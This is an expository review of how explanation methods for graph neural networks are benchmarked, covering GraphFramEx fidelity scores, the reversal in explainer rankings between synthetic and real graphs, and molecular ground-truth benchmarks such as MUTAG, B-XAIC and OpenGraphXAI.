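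Three of the twelve methods are baselines that don't use the GNN. One gives random scores, one favours edges close to the target node, and the third is PageRank. Another three use gradients: saliency (the plain gradient), Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM. The remaining six alter the input and measure how the output changes: PGExplainer, PGM-Explainer, SubgraphX, two versions of GNNExplainer, and Occlusion, which deletes one edge at a time and records how much the prediction changes. For each dataset, the team trained a GCN, explained its predictions for 100 test nodes and averaged the results over five random seeds.

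### Three user needs

*GraphFramEx* starts from three choices that a user has to make before any scoring.

The user first chooses whether the explanation should account for the GNN's prediction, right or wrong (a "model" focus), or for the true label (a "phenomenon" focus). The user then chooses between a soft mask and a hard one, and finally decides how to trim the mask. Keeping a fixed percentage of edges makes the explanation's size depend on the graph. Keeping all edges above a threshold makes it depend on the explainer, since some methods give even their best edges scores below 0.5. The main comparison keeps the top $k = 10$ edges, because keeping the top $k$ gives explanations of similar size across graphs and explainers.

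The focus changes the fidelity formulas. *GraphFramEx* counts changed labels instead of changes in probability. Let $y_i$ be the true label of node $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ the GNN's prediction on the full graph and $\hat{y}_i^{E}$ its prediction on the explanation alone. The two versions of Fidelity- are

$$\text{phenomenon: } \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big|\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i) - \mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i^{E} = y_i)\Big| \qquad \text{model: } \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i^{E} \neq \hat{y}_i)$$

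where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Fidelity+ has the same form, with the prediction on the graph without the explanation in place of $\hat{y}_i^{E}$. Under the model focus, a Fidelity+ of 0.6 means that removing the explanation changed the predicted label of 60 per cent of the nodes.

### The characterization score

Fidelity+ measures whether an explanation is necessary for the prediction, and Fidelity- whether it is sufficient. The characterization score combines them as the weighted harmonic mean of Fidelity+ and 1 minus Fidelity-:

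$$\text{charact} = \frac{w_+ + w_-}{\dfrac{w_+}{\text{Fidelity+}} + \dfrac{w_-}{1 - \text{Fidelity-}}}$$

With Fidelity+ at 0.6, Fidelity- at 0.1 and both weights at 0.5, the score is

$$\frac{1}{0.5/0.6 + 0.5/0.9} = \frac{1}{0.833 + 0.556} = 0.72$$

A user who cares mostly about sufficiency could set $w_-$ to 0.8 and $w_+$ to 0.2, which raises the score to 0.82. Swapping the two weights lowers it to 0.64. *GraphFramEx* uses equal weights in its comparisons.

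A harmonic mean stays low unless both parts are high. An explainer with a perfect Fidelity+ of 1 but a Fidelity- of 0.9 scores 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.55. The score is still in use. PyTorch Geometric, a software library for GNNs, includes a function for it, and *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026) cites that function.

Because the formula uses averages over many nodes, it can give the same score to explainers that differ in an important way. Suppose one explainer's output is both necessary and sufficient for half of the nodes and neither for the rest. A second explainer's output is necessary but not sufficient for half of the nodes, and sufficient but not necessary for the others. Both have a Fidelity+ and a Fidelity- of 0.5, so both score 0.5, although the second never gives an explanation that is both necessary and sufficient.

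### The reversal

On the real graphs, the team ranked the explainers by their characterization scores, averaged over all ten datasets and the four combinations of focus and mask. Saliency ranked first of the twelve and was also the fastest. Gradient methods as a group beat those that alter the input, including GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX, three methods designed specifically for GNNs. On the synthetic graphs, PageRank performed best. No method led on every measure.

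PageRank does well on planted motifs because the motifs surround the target node and, when all nodes have identical features, only position distinguishes one neighbour from another. In a citation network, however, a paper on machine learning might cite three others on machine learning and one on biology. PageRank scores these four edges only by position, so its scores don't reflect that the biology paper is evidence for another label, whereas a gradient depends on how the GNN uses each paper's words.

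Saliency's win also agrees with other comparisons. In a 2025 review, He and colleagues describe saliency as a consistently strong baseline that often outperforms more sophisticated methods, and note that some explainers do well on synthetic data but are brittle on real data. Their proof about GNNExplainer's mask suggests a possible reason. The best mask weight for a consistently helpful edge is 1, however small the edge's effect, whereas Integrated Gradients and Occlusion give such edges graded scores in a GNN with a single linear layer. If a node has 40 helpful edges and the test keeps only ten, a method that mainly separates helpful edges from harmful ones has little basis for choosing the ten. The problem hardly arises in a six-edge house. This explanation is an extrapolation from a very simple network, and the trained GCNs had two or three layers.

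### The audit of earlier papers

*GraphFramEx* also examined eleven papers that introduced explainers for node classification, along with four surveys and comparisons. In most of the eleven, the explainers ranked differently on planted motifs than on real data. The exception was the comparison by Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, whose infection, community and saturation tasks gave results consistent with those on real data.

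The audit suggests that the reversal is not limited to one team's experiments. The audit cannot show why the reversal occurs, because the papers used different explainers, datasets and scores, and researchers introducing a method have some freedom in choosing all three. The exception is encouraging for harder artificial tasks, but a single study is weak evidence that results on those tasks predict performance on real graphs.

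The audit also shows that researchers had rarely tested explainers on inaccurate GNNs. Seven of the eleven papers reported their GNNs' accuracy, and in six of those it was at least 0.84. The seventh, the paper on ZORRO, explained GNNs with accuracies from 0.48 to 0.79.

### Explaining inaccurate models

Real tasks are often harder. In *GraphFramEx*, the GCNs' accuracy was between 0.90 and 1.00 on the synthetic graphs with planted motifs, but between 0.29 and 0.93 on the real graphs. The study goes further than earlier comparisons by reporting these figures, examining explanations of wrong predictions and separating the phenomenon focus from the model focus. But it does not hold accuracy constant between the synthetic and real data.

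Under the phenomenon version of fidelity, a useless explanation can score higher when the GNN is less accurate. Suppose the GNN mislabels every node, whether it is given only the explanation or only the rest of the graph. If it was right about every node on the full graph, Fidelity+ and Fidelity- are both 1, so the characterization score is 0. If it was right about only 29 per cent of nodes, both fidelity scores are 0.29. The explanation then appears to be 71 per cent sufficient and gets a characterization score of 0.41.

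The explanation did not improve. The GNN had already misclassified most of the nodes, so they had no correct prediction to lose. The model-focused score avoids this problem because it ignores the true label. Ranking explainers within one dataset is safer than comparing scores between datasets, because all the explainers are applied to the same GNN. But an average over ten datasets and both kinds of focus mixes scores with different ranges.

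### Fraud on eBay

The team also applied its protocol to a graph of eBay transactions, as an example of data from a working fraud-detection system. The graph has 288,853 nodes and about 1.2 million edges. Of the nodes, 207,749 are transactions and the rest are entities, such as buyer accounts, payment tokens, email addresses, IP addresses and shipping addresses. An edge connects a transaction to each entity it involves, so two purchases sent to the same address share a neighbour. Only 3,081 transactions, or 1.48 per cent, are fraudulent, and these are the ones the team set out to explain. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of performance here, because a model that labelled every transaction legitimate would be right 98.5 per cent of the time.

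These transactions have no ground-truth explanations, so the study judges an explanation by how much the GNN's prediction depends on it, as measured by Fidelity+ and Fidelity-. The paper also reports what eBay's risk specialists expect from experience. They expect that features describing the user usually contribute most, because a sudden change in behaviour may mean that someone has taken over the account. Among entities, they expect that payment tokens are usually the strongest evidence that fraud has spread, because a purchase is more suspicious if its token appeared in an earlier proven fraud. These expectations could be used to test whether an explanation is plausible, but a high characterization score does not show that an explanation meets them.

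The design of the graph also affects what some explainers can find. Each transaction has 114 features, while the features of entities such as payment tokens are all zero. Integrated Gradients gives a score of 0 to any input that equals its baseline, and *GraphFramEx* uses a baseline of zeros. If the method scores node features, every payment token therefore gets 0, even if the GNN detects the fraud through a shared token. Scoring the edges avoids this. Planted-motif tests could not have exposed the problem, because all of their nodes have the same features.

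### What the comparison isolates

*GraphFramEx* holds the explainers and the basic type of GNN constant, but much else changes between the two groups of datasets:

| | Planted motifs | Real graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Node features | identical | 500 to 4,714 per node |
| Source of the label | position in a motif | topic, web traffic, type of page and others |
| Edges per node | few | 1.4 (CiteSeer) to 42 (Squirrel) |
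| Layers in the GCN | 3 | 2 |
| Accuracy of the GCN | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.29 to 0.93 |
| Answer key | yes | no |

Any of these differences could contribute to the reversal. A GCN with three layers draws on a wider neighbourhood than one with two. The fixed limit of ten edges can cover a whole house or ring, or all the direct neighbours of a typical node in Cora, but only a small part of a node's neighbourhood in Squirrel. The real graphs have no ground-truth explanations, so explanation accuracy cannot be measured on them, and distribution shift can affect the remaining scores.

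Informative features are the most likely cause, because they explain both PageRank's success on one group and its loss of the lead on the other. This would be fairly simple to test by adding informative features to the planted-motif graphs, or replacing the features in Cora with constants, then retraining the GNNs and ranking the explainers again. If PageRank lost its lead in the first case or gained it in the second, features would be the cause. The original comparison does not separate features from the other possible causes. It does show that the ranking on these planted motifs was a poor guide to the ranking on these real graphs, which is enough to undermine choosing an explainer by its score on BA-Shapes.

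The tests covered only node classification, so the team left out molecules. The result may not carry over to tasks where the GNN labels a whole graph.

### Later studies that support or dispute it

*GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023), which has the same lead author as *GraphFramEx*, reported results that conflict with the success of gradient methods. It tested explainers on six graph classification datasets, of which two were artificial, three consisted of molecules and one of handwritten digits turned into graphs. It removed the edges that each explainer ranked highest, trained the GNN further on the reduced graphs and measured its accuracy. If accuracy stayed high, the removed edges had held little information that the GNN could not get elsewhere. By this test, gradient methods and Occlusion chose the least informative edges on every dataset except Benzene, and GNNExplainer and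 PGM-Explainer did better.

However, this test is not a good basis for ranking explainers, because it hardly separates the right answer from a random one. On all the datasets with an answer key except Benzene, removing random edges lowered accuracy about as much as removing the edges in the key. Benzene, where the difference was clear, is also the only dataset where gradient methods did not come last. The additional training also changes the GNN, so the result reflects what a GNN can learn from the remaining edges, not only what the original GNN used.

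Amara and colleagues' results from before the additional training are stronger evidence against a simple contrast between synthetic and real data. They ranked explainers by how well a soft mask preserved the prediction. Grad-CAM and Occlusion led on one synthetic dataset and three real ones, but GNNExplainer, random scores and the ground-truth explanation (where there was one) did better on the other synthetic dataset, BA-2Motifs, and on BBBP, a set of real molecules.

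In *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026) removed two of the differences that complicate *GraphFramEx*. They used the same GCN architecture for artificial and real graphs, and the nodes had informative features in both. In the artificial graphs, raised gene activity marked a hub and its neighbours, a connected pathway, or a cascade in which activity increases at each step. The real graph was a network of interacting proteins, with gene activity from 1,222 samples from a breast cancer dataset. The GCN classified every artificial test graph correctly and had a balanced accuracy of 89.7 per cent on the real data.

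They compared saliency, Integrated Gradients, GNNExplainer and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the prediction back through the network and divides it among the inputs. On artificial data they measured the share of an explainer's total score that fell on the true nodes. On real data they looked at the neighbourhoods of four known cancer genes. The enrichment ratio measures how strongly the scores concentrate there, and AUC how well the scores rank those genes above the rest of the network:

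| Explainer | Hub | Pathway | Cascade | Enrichment, real data | AUC, real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 4.4 to 11.2 | about 0.3 |
| LRP | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 1.6 to 2.9 | about 0.4 |
| Saliency | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.50 | about 2 | about 0.6 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.49 | below 0.3 | about 0.4 |

The ranking did not reverse when measured by enrichment. Integrated Gradients still ranked first, and GNNExplainer did badly, although GNNExplainer's highest-scoring node had always been a true one in the artificial hubs and pathways. Around the gene BRCA1, GNNExplainer's average score rose from 0.005 one step away to 0.066 four steps away, while that of Integrated Gradients fell from 0.047 to 0.0001. However, saliency ranked first and Integrated Gradients last when measured by AUC, so whether the artificial results carried over depends on the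 measure. Both measures test plausibility, since they are based on agreement with known cancer biology, and the GCN may have relied on other genes. Still, the enrichment results fit the idea that rankings transfer better when the artificial nodes have informative features too.

Synthetic and real graphs also differ in size, which can change the results. In *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026), two methods failed for reasons unrelated to features. A baseline that searches at random for counterfactual explanations succeeded much less often on larger data because it ran out of time, and GCFExplainer produced unreasonably large explanations on the more complex real graphs.

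*B-cos GNNs* (2026) treats it as established that conclusions from a few synthetic datasets often fail to transfer, so it chooses its tests from several domains. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares eight explainers on ten tasks, but by other measures, such as stability. Neither GInX-Eval nor the breast cancer study included PageRank, so neither tested the most striking part of the reversal.

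Research on GNNs themselves offers a more exact way to test whether rankings on synthetic graphs hold on real ones. *GraphUniverse* (2025), which introduced a generator of synthetic graphs, ranked GNN models on synthetic data and on six real datasets, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the rankings, which is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed. Rankings on its own graphs correlated strongly and positively with those on real data, while rankings on graphs from an older generator, GraphWorld, produced several negative correlations. The main analysis left out simple baseline models because including them inflated the correlation.

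The same calculation for explainers would show how general the reversal is. With $n$ methods, no ties and $d_i$ the number of places that method $i$ moves, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

If one of twelve explainers fell from first place to last and the other eleven each moved up by one, $\rho$ would still be 0.54, so the top explainer can change even when most of the ranking carries over. Reporting $\rho$ with and without PageRank and the other baselines would let readers tell whether only a method that ignores the GNN did worse or the order of the explainers that people use also changed.

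## Molecules whose labels have a known chemical reason

Most real graphs with a ground-truth explanation are molecules. Chemists have linked many groups of atoms to particular properties, and software can search millions of molecules for a given group. Nothing comparable exists for payment networks or web pages. Fontanesi and colleagues mention one exception outside chemistry, a power-grid dataset whose ground-truth explanations come from simulations of cascading failures.

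Some molecular labels come from laboratory tests, such as tests of whether a substance causes mutations. The explanation used as the answer key is then a chemical hypothesis about the result, and it may be wrong or incomplete. Other labels come from a program that checks whether a molecule contains a particular structure, such as a benzene ring. That answer key is correct by definition, because the program bases the label on the ring. Even so, a GNN may predict the label well using other features of the molecule.

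### Expert rules for mutagenic molecules

The best-known laboratory labels are those of MUTAG, a name that researchers use for at least three collections. *RelEx* (2020), another explainer paper, used the oldest, a set of 188 nitro compounds built around aromatic rings. The GNNExplainer and PGExplainer papers used a collection of 4,337 molecules, also known as Mutagenicity. *B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) lists a version with about 1,800. The difference matters because every molecule in the oldest collection contains an NO₂ group, so the presence of NO₂ cannot explain why a molecule there belongs to one class rather than the other, even if an explainer marks it.

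Researchers also disagree about the ground truth for MUTAG. *XGNN* (2020), which generates typical graphs for each class that a GNN predicts, treated the dataset as having none. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) used NO₂ groups attached to carbon rings. *GNNX-BENCH* (2023), a comparison of explainers, took the best explanation of one molecule to be a benzene ring with its NO₂ group. The GraphXAI library has the longest list of chemical groups that count as ground truth.

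| Source | Groups counted as the reason |
|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | carbon rings, NH₂, NO₂ |
| PGExplainer paper | NH₂, NO₂ |
| Yuan and colleagues | carbon rings, NO₂ |
| *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* | NO₂ attached to a carbon ring |
| *GNNX-BENCH* | benzene ring with its NO₂ |
| GraphXAI | NH₂, NO₂, aliphatic halides, nitroso and azo groups |

The same explanation can score very differently depending on the key. Nitrobenzene, for example, is a ring of six carbon atoms with one NO₂ group. It has nine bonds, not counting those to hydrogen: six in the ring, one between the ring and the nitrogen, and two between the nitrogen and the oxygens. Suppose an explainer selects the three bonds outside the ring. If the key consists of the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds, precision and intersection over union are both 0.67. If the key consists of the ring and the whole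 NO₂ group, which is all nine bonds, precision rises to 1 and intersection over union falls to 0.33.

Without a fixed key, evaluators can count almost any chemically familiar group as a correct explanation. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) credits its method with finding an OH group on the aromatic ring of a mutagenic molecule, although none of the keys above includes OH.

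Two experiments give some evidence of what GNNs trained on these labels respond to. In *GNNInterpreter*, each test graph joined a random six-node graph to five three-node groups, of which zero to five were NO₂. Across 1,000 graphs for each number of NO₂ groups, the GNN predicted "mutagen" with more confidence as the number rose, and it seemed to default to "non-mutagen" unless the graph contained enough of them. An explainer would then have little to mark in graphs that the GNN classifies as non-mutagens. The experiment shows that this GNN responds to NO₂, but not how much its predictions about real molecules depend on it, because the test graphs were not real molecules.

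The second experiment suggests the opposite. In *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2025) changed the weights of the explanatory edges and of all other edges separately in copies of the molecules, then gave the copies to a trained GCN. On MUTAG, the GCN could still classify accurately when the explanatory edges had low weights and the others had high ones. They suspect that it relied on spurious structures in the rest of the molecule. Because the labels come from laboratory tests, it is also possible that those structures do help to cause mutations and the key leaves them out.

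### Labels computed from a rule

Computed labels remove the second possibility. *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues, 2020) used them for the first large comparison of explainers on molecules. In one task, the label is whether a molecule contains a benzene ring. In a second, it is whether the molecule contains both fluorine and a carbonyl (a carbon atom double-bonded to oxygen), and in a third, whether it contains both an unbranched carbon chain and a carbonyl. A fourth task requires three groups at once. The answer key consists of the atoms in the required groups, and if a molecule contains a group several times, the scoring uses the best match.

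The datasets contain equal numbers of molecules with both groups, with only the first, with only the second and with neither. This balance makes accuracy a useful test of whether a GNN detects both groups. For example, a GNN that detects only fluorine can correctly classify the half of the molecules without it as negative. But only half of the molecules with fluorine also have a carbonyl, and the GNN cannot distinguish them from the rest, so it misclassifies at least a quarter of the dataset. Its accuracy cannot exceed 75 per cent, the same as always answering "no".

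For each task, Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues scored explanations only for the best tenth of the GNNs they trained, all of which exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. These GNNs must have used evidence for every required group, which is a much stronger conclusion than accuracy permits on MUTAG. But they need not have used every atom listed in the answer key. A GNN that recognises a carbonyl mainly by its oxygen relies little on the carbon, and an explainer that correctly left out the carbon would score lower.

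CAM and Integrated Gradients matched the keys best, and GCN was the easiest architecture to explain. Attention weights, which set how much each neighbour counts in some GNNs, made poor explanations. Explanation accuracy also declined late in training even when the GNN was not overfitting. This suggests that how a GNN uses the declared reason can change while its predictions stay as good as before.

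Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues also manipulated what the GNNs learned. Half of the training molecules contained neither of two groups, P and Q, and the other half contained P. The labels depended only on P, but the researchers gradually raised the share of P molecules that also contained Q. As this share rose, the GNNs became worse at recognising molecules with P alone and better at recognising those with both. A GNN trained this way can score highly on similar data while relying partly on Q, which does not affect the labels.

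A faithful explainer should mark Q more strongly the more the GNN depends on it. CAM and Integrated Gradients did this most consistently. This is better evidence of faithfulness than their match with the key, because the experimenters deliberately changed the GNN's behaviour and checked whether the explanations changed with it.

### Retraining the GNN under ten seeds

Chen and colleagues provide recent scores on these tasks. Earlier studies often trained one GNN and repeated only the explainer with ten random seeds. They instead trained a new GNN for each seed and applied the explainer to it. Besides GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, they tested ReFine, which learns a mask for each class before adjusting it to a single graph, and two methods designed to reduce distribution shift. MixupExplainer combines an explanation with part of another graph, and ProxyExplainer generates a more realistic graph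 around it. The average AUROCs were:

| Explainer | MUTAG, GCN | MUTAG, GIN | Benzene, GCN | Benzene, GIN | Fluoride-Carbonyl, GCN | Fluoride-Carbonyl, GIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| PGExplainer | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| ReFine | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| MixupExplainer | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
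| ProxyExplainer | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.61 |

No explainer performs well consistently. On MUTAG, MixupExplainer scores highest with GCN but falls below chance with GIN. On Alkane-Carbonyl, PGExplainer drops from 0.78 with GCN to 0.50 with GIN.

Scores also vary widely between seeds. PGExplainer's standard deviation on MUTAG with GCN is 0.27, about half of its mean, so a study that trained only one GNN could have reported a much higher or lower score. Different seeds may produce GNNs that rely on different parts of the molecule, or PGExplainer's training may be unstable. The experiment changed the GNN's seed and PGExplainer's seed together, so it cannot separate these causes.

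The GCNs classified only 77 per cent of test molecules correctly on MUTAG and 75 per cent on Fluoride-Carbonyl. This version of Fluoride-Carbonyl has 8,671 molecules and may be balanced differently from the original, so the earlier limit of 75 per cent may not apply. Still, a GCN that misclassifies a quarter of the test molecules has not learned an exact rule about fluorine and carbonyls. PGExplainer's score of 0.78, one of the best in the table, therefore measures agreement with a rule that the GCN did not follow consistently.

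Chen and colleagues' remedy raises the same question. Explainers such as PGExplainer give edges fractional weights, which ordinary training graphs do not contain. Chen and colleagues therefore train a surrogate GNN on molecules with such weights and explain the surrogate instead. On MUTAG with GCN, this raised PGExplainer's AUROC from 0.53 to 0.77. But the surrogate and the original GCN agreed on only 80 per cent of the test molecules, compared with about 66 per cent for two unrelated models of the same accuracy. For the other 20 per cent, PGExplainer was explaining a prediction that the original GCN did not make. The explanations' better match with the key does not prove that they describe the original GCN better, because the surrogate may simply rely more on the parts of the molecule that the key marks.

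### B-XAIC

The older rule-based tasks are few and simple. B-XAIC, which Proszewska and colleagues released in 2025, has seven tasks on the same 50,000 molecules from ChEMBL 35, a public database of 2.5 million molecules with drug-like properties. Three tasks are to detect boron, phosphorus and halogen atoms, respectively. Another is to detect indole, a benzene ring fused to a five-membered ring containing nitrogen. The PAINS task is to detect any of a list of structures that often cause false positives in drug screening. The last two are to determine whether a molecule has more than four rings, and whether any ring has more than six atoms.

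The following table gives the F1 scores of two GNNs, which combine precision and recall on the labels, next to the average share of atoms in the key, where there is one:

| Task | Positive molecules | Atoms in key | F1, GCN | F1, GIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boron | 2% | 4% | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Phosphorus | 13% | 4% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Halogen | 56% | 6% | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Indole | 37% | 31% | 88.3 | 98.3 |
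| PAINS | 33% | 34% | 79.9 | 92.9 |
| More than four rings | 30% | 64% | 87.3 | 99.6 |
| Ring of more than six atoms | 6% | 50% | 91.3 | 93.0 |

B-XAIC uses two scores because some molecules have nothing to mark. The subgraph-explanation score is the AUROC against the key in molecules that have one. The null-explanation score applies where no part should stand out, such as a molecule without boron in the boron task. There the explainer passes if none of its scores is an outlier. Let $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ be the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the scores. An outlier lies outside

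$$\big[\,Q_1 - 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1),\ \ Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1)\,\big]$$

If the middle half of the scores lies between 0.1 and 0.3, for example, an atom with a score above 0.6 makes the explanation fail. With GIN, the explainers had these averages across tasks:

| Explainer | Atoms: null | Atoms: subgraph | Bonds: null | Bonds: subgraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
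| Saliency | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Input × gradient | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| Deconvolution | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| GraphMask | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| PGExplainer | – | – | 0.05 | 0.37 |

Gradient methods are best at finding the right atoms but often highlight atoms when there are none to find. GNNExplainer and GraphMask do better on null explanations, but their subgraph scores are close to chance. Proszewska and colleagues rank the explainers by the average of the two scores. This is a poor way to rank them, because an explainer that gave every atom the same score would average 0.75. It would get 1 for null explanations, since it would never produce an outlier, and 0.5 for subgraphs. No combination of GNN and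 explainer in the paper averages more than 0.69.

The null score also assumes that the GNN treats all atoms alike when the group is absent. This is reasonable for boron but less so for indole, because a molecule without indole may contain a similar pair of fused rings with oxygen in place of nitrogen. A GNN could respond to those rings and still predict that indole is absent. A faithful explanation might then mark the ring atoms and fail as a result.

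The subgraph score is the more useful of the two, provided GIN relies on the atoms in the key. Proszewska and colleagues argue that GIN's nearly perfect performance suggests it does, but they list as a limitation that they cannot guarantee this. *Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis* (2025) follows their recommendation and compares its method only with explanations of GIN.

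For boron, phosphorus and halogens, the assumption is fairly safe. The group is a single atom, the GNN receives the element as an input, and it would be hard to reach an F1 of nearly 100 without using the element. The explainers also did best on these tasks and worst on the two ring tasks, where the assumption is weak.

A GNN can count rings without finding any. In a connected molecule, the number of rings equals the number of bonds minus the number of atoms plus one. If $d_v$ is the number of bonds at atom $v$, leaving out hydrogen, this is

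$$\text{rings} = 1 + \sum_v \left(\frac{d_v}{2} - 1\right)$$

GIN adds up the messages from each atom's neighbours, so it can easily learn $d_v$, and if it also sums over all atoms it can compute the formula. An atom with two bonds contributes 0 to the sum. All six atoms in benzene have two bonds, so they contribute nothing, yet the formula still gives one ring. An atom with three bonds contributes ½ whether or not it belongs to a ring, and the end of a chain contributes −½. A faithful explanation of a GNN that uses this formula would mark branching points and chain ends and would score badly against a key that lists ring atoms.

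It is not known whether GIN learned this formula, but the formula shows that a model can reach an F1 of 99.6 while ignoring the declared reason. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) left ring patterns out of a later benchmark because standard message-passing GNNs cannot, in general, detect specific rings.

The GNNs hardly learned the large-ring task. Only 5.5 per cent of the molecules are positive, so a classifier that always predicted "no" would have an F1 of about 92 per cent if the score weights the two classes by size. Three versions of ProtGNN, a self-explainable model, all scored 91.6 per cent, which suggests that they predicted "no" for every molecule. GCN scored slightly lower and GIN only slightly higher, at 93.0 per cent. A low explanation score on this task is therefore weak evidence of a poor explainer. According to the paper's discussion, GIN exceeds 98 per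 cent on all tasks, but its reported scores for large rings and PAINS are lower.

Across architectures, more accurate GNNs tended to have better subgraph scores, especially on PAINS. This fits the idea that accurate GNNs rely more on the key, but it doesn't show how accurate a GNN must be for its explanations to be a fair test of the explanation method.

Later results on four of the same tasks also conflict with the original ranking. In *NICE*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured explanations by F1 and found that PGExplainer beat random scores by 47 to 29 on indole and 46 to 29 on PAINS. In the original study, PGExplainer came last on bonds, with an AUROC below chance. The two teams trained their own GNNs and used different metrics, so which explainer scores well does not depend only on the molecules and their keys.

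### OpenGraphXAI

Both kinds of key described so far require someone to name the important groups in advance. Fontanesi and colleagues automated this step by searching existing datasets for patterns that separate the classes. Their method uses Weisfeiler–Leman colouring, an old algorithm for testing whether two graphs could be identical.

Every atom starts with a colour that stands for its element. In each round, an atom receives a new colour determined by the colours of its neighbours in the previous round:

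$$c_v^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{Hash}\big(\{c_u^{(\ell-1)} : u \in \mathcal{N}_v\}\big)$$

Hash assigns a different colour to each different collection of neighbour colours, counting repeats. Propan-1-ol, without its hydrogen atoms, is a chain of three carbons and an oxygen. Two rounds give the following colours, with letters as names:

| Atom | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First carbon | C | a (neighbour: C) | d (neighbour: b) |
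| Second carbon | C | b (neighbours: C, C) | e (neighbours: a, c) |
| Third carbon | C | c (neighbours: C, O) | f (neighbours: a, b) |
| Oxygen | O | a (neighbour: C) | g (neighbour: c) |

After one round, the first carbon and the oxygen have the same colour because each has a single carbon neighbour. After two rounds, all four atoms have different colours. Colour d now means "an atom with one neighbour, which has two carbon neighbours". This colour does not occur in propan-2-ol. That molecule has the same atoms, but its oxygen is attached to the middle carbon, which therefore has three neighbours.

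The colouring closely resembles message passing. A message-passing GNN with $\ell$ layers cannot distinguish more than $\ell$ rounds of colouring can, and GIN can in principle match them. So if a colour separates two classes, a suitable GNN can learn the separation.

To find such colours, the method counts how many graphs of each class contain each colour $c$ and takes the difference:

$$\Delta\mathrm{freq}(c) = \mathrm{freq}_1(c) - \mathrm{freq}_0(c)$$

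The colours with the largest and smallest differences become candidates. For a candidate typical of class 1, the method keeps only the class 1 molecules that contain it and the class 0 molecules that do not. Some benchmarks instead use two colours, one for each class. The key consists of every atom within $\ell$ bonds of an atom with the chosen colour, where $\ell$ is the number of rounds. For colour d in propan-1-ol, the key is the chain of three carbons. Fontanesi and colleagues use a fragment of this kind, CH₃–CH₂–CH₂, as their example.

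The OpenGraphXAI collection contains 15 benchmarks built in this way. The molecules come from tests of toxicity and of activity against cancer cells. The paper reports 11 source datasets but lists only ten. Each benchmark has between 901 and 5,872 molecules, and the published colours are enough to generate more than 2,000 other benchmarks. The keys need not correspond to any group that a chemist would recognise.

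### What the discarded molecules change

Fontanesi and colleagues call each benchmark "essentially a synthetic restriction of the original classification task". Suppose, for example, that a dataset has 1,000 molecules in each of two classes, and that a colour occurs in 600 molecules of class 1 and 150 of class 0. A rule that assigns molecules with the colour to class 1 and the rest to class 0 would be right for 72.5 per cent of the dataset. The method keeps the 600 molecules of class 1 that have the colour and the 850 of class 0 that lack it, and discards the 550 that contradict the rule. The rule is therefore always right on the benchmark.

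The molecules and patterns are real, and the patterns are often less regular than a house or a ring. But a GNN trained on the benchmark no longer has to learn what makes a substance toxic, so explanations of its predictions don't show why a substance is toxic. The benchmark tests whether an explainer can find a pattern that perfectly predicts the label in a realistic molecule. This is still an improvement on using a random base graph, where the motif may be the only structure of its kind.

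The restriction does not guarantee that the GNN relies on the chosen pattern. The search does not check whether another feature separates the remaining molecules equally well, as average degree does in BA-2Motifs. Part of the pattern may also be enough to separate them. In the published settings for the "charlie" benchmark, for example, the key for class 0 takes no rounds of colouring, so it is a single kind of atom, while the key for class 1 takes three rounds and covers everything within three bonds. The GNN that Fontanesi and colleagues selected has only one layer, which cannot recognise a three-round pattern, yet its F1 on the test set is 1.000. It could achieve this by detecting the class 0 atom and predicting class 1 whenever that atom is absent.

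The explainers' AUROCs on charlie fit this account. Integrated Gradients scored 1.00 on class 0 and 0.41 on class 1. If the GNN did not use that key, a low score on class 1 does not mean the explainer failed.

| Benchmark and class | Rounds | Saliency | Integrated Gradients | CAM | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charlie, class 0 | 0 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| charlie, class 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
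| golf, class 0 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| november, class 0 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
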